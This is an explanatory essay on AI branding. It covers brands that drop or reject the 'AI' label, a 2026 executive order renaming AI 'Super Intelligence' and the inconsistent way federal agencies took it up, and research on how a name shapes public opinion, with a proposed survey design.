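Some companies have stopped mentioning AI. At the CES trade show in January 2026, Kevin Terwilliger, Dell's head of product, told reporters that consumers weren't buying computers for their AI features, and that the term probably confused them more than it helped. Dell's new laptops still contained chips designed for AI. A company in this position loses almost nothing by removing the label, and can restore it if fashions change.

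Other companies advertise that they don't use AI. Fast Company's *The AI backlash is a danger for every brand now* compares them to food companies that declare their products free of genetically modified ingredients. The radio and podcast company iHeartMedia uses the slogan "Guaranteed Human" and has pledged not to use AI-generated presenters or music. Unilever's soap brand Dove and the American underwear and clothing brand Aerie have promised to keep AI-made images out of their marketing. Polaroid advertised on posters that AI can't generate sand between your toes.

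Aerie has the best-known results. In October 2025 it promised to use no AI and no retouching, and its post got more than 44,000 likes, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *从欧莱雅到联合利华* (2026). Aerie's comparable sales (which exclude the effect of opening or closing shops) rose by 18% in the last quarter of that year. The article credits the pledge, but comparable sales had already grown by 11% in the previous quarter, which was mostly over before the promise. Aerie has also advertised with unretouched photographs for over a decade, so its customers may have been responding to that older policy, to Christmas, or to the clothes. Without a comparison to a similar brand that made no pledge, the 18% rise is very weak evidence that rejecting AI increased sales.

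iHeartMedia supported its slogan with its own research, in which about 90% of consumers said they wanted their media to come from real humans, even though most of them used AI tools. But what people tell surveys about AI-made content is a poor guide to what they click on, and the company has published nothing comparable on whether more people listened.

A claim to be human-made is also hard to check. When Nike posted on X that the tennis player Jannik Sinner's win wasn't "just history", one user complained that the sentence was typical of ChatGPT, and hundreds of people responded. Fast Company found the accusation unconvincing, since writers used that construction long before chatbots. For its World Cup advertisement featuring Lionel Messi, Cristiano Ronaldo, Kylian Mbappé and Vinícius Júnior, Lego released behind-the-scenes footage to prove that people had made it by hand. Such footage is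 more believable than the words "no AI" because it is expensive to produce.

Most of these promises cover only part of what a company does. L'Oréal bans lifelike AI-generated faces, skin and bodies from its public advertising but allows AI for layouts and colour correction. Unilever won't use AI faces or skin to show what its products do. Both companies use AI to develop products, so a shampoo that AI helped formulate can appear in an advertisement promoted as AI-free.

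This seems hypocritical, but it matches surveys in which buyers say they mind AI more in advertising than in products. A beauty company also has a practical reason, because a computer-made face can't show that a cream works on skin.

"Human-made" labels may help the companies that use them while making everyone else's AI look worse, because they imply that AI is something to avoid. Experience with genetically modified food suggests that disclosing what a product contains can instead reduce opposition to it. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk found in 2018 that opposition to such food fell by 19% in Vermont, relative to the rest of the United States, after the state required labels on it. Shoppers may have felt more in control once they could see which products to avoid. Nobody knows whether AI labels would work the same way, and the experiments on labelled advertisements are not encouraging.

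### The order to say "Super Intelligence"

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) is the text of Executive Order 14434, which President Donald Trump signed on September 29. The order directs federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old terms, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

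Trump gave his main reason a week earlier at the UN General Assembly, where he said that the word "artificial" "makes intelligence fake", as quoted in Schwartz (2026), *'Artificial' or 'super'?* The order itself gives a different reason, that today's leading systems do much more than imitate human intelligence. Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, told the news agency AFP that there was also a political motive, because the White House was worried that the backlash against AI and data centres could stifle economic growth and let China take the lead. The South African broadcaster eNCA carried the story as *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026).

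The new name had little market research behind it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that Trump asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between two names, and "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes. "Artificial intelligence" wasn't an option. After the vote, on October 8, Trump said the White House would consider anyone who refused to use the new term an "ENEMY", but he didn't explain what that would mean.

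For now, the order gives SI the same definition that federal law gives AI, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people set. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a proper legal definition of SI to Congress, along with any changes to the existing definition of AI (Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*). The deadline was November 28. No proposal appears to have become public by early December, although Kratsios may have submitted one privately.

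The order binds only the federal government, but some executives have followed it anyway. The leaders of six technology companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed the copy Trump posted. Meta has used the term in some of its communications. An industry lobbyist predicted to AFP that most companies would use it when writing to the administration, because the name "isn't a fight you need to pick".

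Elon Musk was more enthusiastic, posting on X on October 4, "No more AI. SI. It's better." When someone asked about renaming his AI company from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, he said he would, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says He Will Rename a Company* (2026). The company had already changed its name from xAI earlier in the year. As of October 4, no company statement or official filing had confirmed the second change, and Musk often announces things that arrive late. Some companies' share prices have risen after they adopted a fashionable name, but this change would mainly please the president.

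### A name that was already taken

Musk illustrated his post with the cover of *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The choice was odd, because the book is largely about how a machine much cleverer than people might escape their control. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually every field. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that such a machine could design even better machines, leaving human intelligence far behind. In *'Super Intelligence'*, a guide for readers of the military news site Defense One, Croxton (2026) pointed out that Trump had picked "an existing term of art".

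Under the order, even a simple spam filter is a Super Intelligence, because it makes predictions for a purpose somebody has chosen. Nothing on sale in 2026 qualifies in the older sense of the term. The new name is as broad as "artificial intelligence", but it also implies an ability that the spam filter plainly lacks, so the government has built hype into the name.

Lawmakers were still using the older meaning. On September 23, six days before Trump signed the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence (Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)). They meant only the type of AI that many researchers fear, but a reader who has learned the government's vocabulary might think the ban covered autocomplete too. The two terms sound the same and differ only in writing, where most people in the field use one word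 without capitals and Trump uses two capitalized words.

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, promised that from 2027 Congress would not use "SI" unless it meant a system close to or past the "high bar" of superintelligence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever term the federal government used. Companies that work with both governments will need two sets of terms. Dickey, an AI and privacy lawyer, notes that federal notices may use "SI" while state laws, contracts and supplier questionnaires still use "AI", and that the two terms may not always refer to the same systems.

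### Confusion among the agencies

Federal agencies were inconsistent almost from the start in adopting "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI. The Pentagon announced a new initiative, Project Meridian, in the old terminology the day after Trump signed the order. The FTC wrote "superintelligence" as one word, the researchers' spelling rather than the president's. The health department ignored the new name in recent press releases, while the National Institutes of Health, part of the same department, put banners on its site warning visitors that they might see both terms. These examples come from Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026). Immigration and Customs Enforcement, however, was already asking companies to build "SI-powered" surveillance for its detention centres.

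In mid-October the government's showcase site, ai.gov, carried slogans about leading the world in SI above links to "AI Education" and the "Presidential AI Challenge". A second site, si.gov, listed the same programmes as "SI Education" and the "Presidential SI Challenge".

The confusion persisted into December. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, published in Newsweek on December 6, found that agencies had mostly complied but often used both terms on the same page. The State Department calls Pax Silica, its programme to secure the AI supply chain, a flagship effort on Super Intelligence, but uses "AI" four times further down. Half of the 12 projects listed in an Energy Department announcement about advancing Super Intelligence had "AI" in their names. Replacing the term in one of them, AI-extended Interfacial Separations (AXIS), would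 also change its acronym to SXIS.

Most of this is ordinary bureaucratic muddle, and it may fade as staff replace old pages. The public hasn't taken up the term either. CNN's Harry Enten reported that "artificial intelligence" had drawn more Google searches than "super intelligence" in all 50 states over the previous month, according to EconoTimes' *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Push Trails 'Artificial Intelligence' Searches* (2026). But people search for the words they know, so this doesn't show whether they like the new name.

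### What a new name can reveal

In principle, renaming AI is a good test of the brand argument, because a new name should reduce hostility if people dislike the word but not if they dislike the technology or the companies that own it. Pollsters don't seem to have published a comparison of "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence", so the best guide is research on other names.

Wording can greatly affect the opinions people report. Since the mid-1980s the researchers who run the General Social Survey, a long-standing American poll, have asked some people whether the country spends too little on "welfare" and others, chosen at random, whether it spends too little on "assistance to the poor". In the early years about a quarter of those asked about "welfare" said too little, compared with more than six in ten of those asked about "assistance to the poor". The two phrases don't mean quite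 the same thing, since "welfare" may bring to mind particular programmes and the people who supposedly abuse them, but a brand consists of the same kind of associations.

The effect of a name can also depend on politics. In 2011 Jonathon Schuldt, Sara Konrath and Norbert Schwarz reported an experiment with 2,267 Americans, in which 60% of Republicans agreed that "climate change" was happening but only 44% agreed that "global warming" was. Democrats responded almost identically to the two terms (86% and 87%). If "super intelligence" becomes associated with Trump, it may similarly sound better to one party and worse to the other. Only 25% of voters in a Quinnipiac poll were satisfied with his approach to AI, so the association would probably put off more people than it attracted.

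Names for new products matter as well. In 2019 Christopher Bryant and Julie Barnett described meat grown from animal cells to 185 people, using one of four names for each person. People liked "clean meat" better than "lab grown meat". Most had probably never tasted it and knew little about it, so they had little besides the name to judge it by. A new name has less influence on opinions of a familiar product, and millions of people already use chatbots.

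Changing a name can also change how people behave. In 2002 Japanese psychiatrists replaced the term for schizophrenia, which meant roughly "mind-split disease", with one closer to "integration disorder". Doctors had avoided the old name because it was so insulting. Within three years of the change, the share of cases in which they told patients their diagnosis rose from 37% to 70%. Even so, people could still fear the illness under its new name.

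Hospitals had an easier case in the 1980s, when they dropped "nuclear" from "nuclear magnetic resonance" and called the scans MRI. The word refers to the nuclei of atoms, but patients could easily connect it with bombs and radioactivity. The scanners don't expose anyone to that kind of radiation, so the new name removed an unfounded fear. Renaming AI could do the same for people who picture the Terminator when they hear "artificial", but it can't do much for a graduate who worries about finding work, because that worry is about what the software does. Dubé also objects to this particular choice of name, telling AFP that if "artificial" already frightens people, "super" sounds "far more worrisome".

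Trump's order is a poor experiment in any case. Everybody who follows the news knows that SI is AI, so a hostile reaction to the new name could come from the technology, from the older meaning of superintelligence, or from Trump. A better test would ask one random half of a sample how they feel about "AI" and the other half about "super intelligence", and also ask each person what they think the term means and which party they support. It would need a large sample. With 1,000 people in each half and opinion divided about evenly, the margin of error on the difference is:

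1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) = 4.4 percentage points

A new name that reduced hostility by three points could therefore go unnoticed. With 5,000 people in each half, the margin falls to about two points.

A third group should hear a plain description, such as "software that writes text and answers questions", because a company that quietly drops the label would use one. Langer and colleagues' results for "computer program" suggest that the gain might be small.

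The pollster would also have to repeat the poll later, since a new name for AI could do well at first simply because nobody has had time to dislike it. When people introduce a polite word for something they look down on, it usually becomes an insult within a generation, a pattern the psychologist Steven Pinker calls the "euphemism treadmill."
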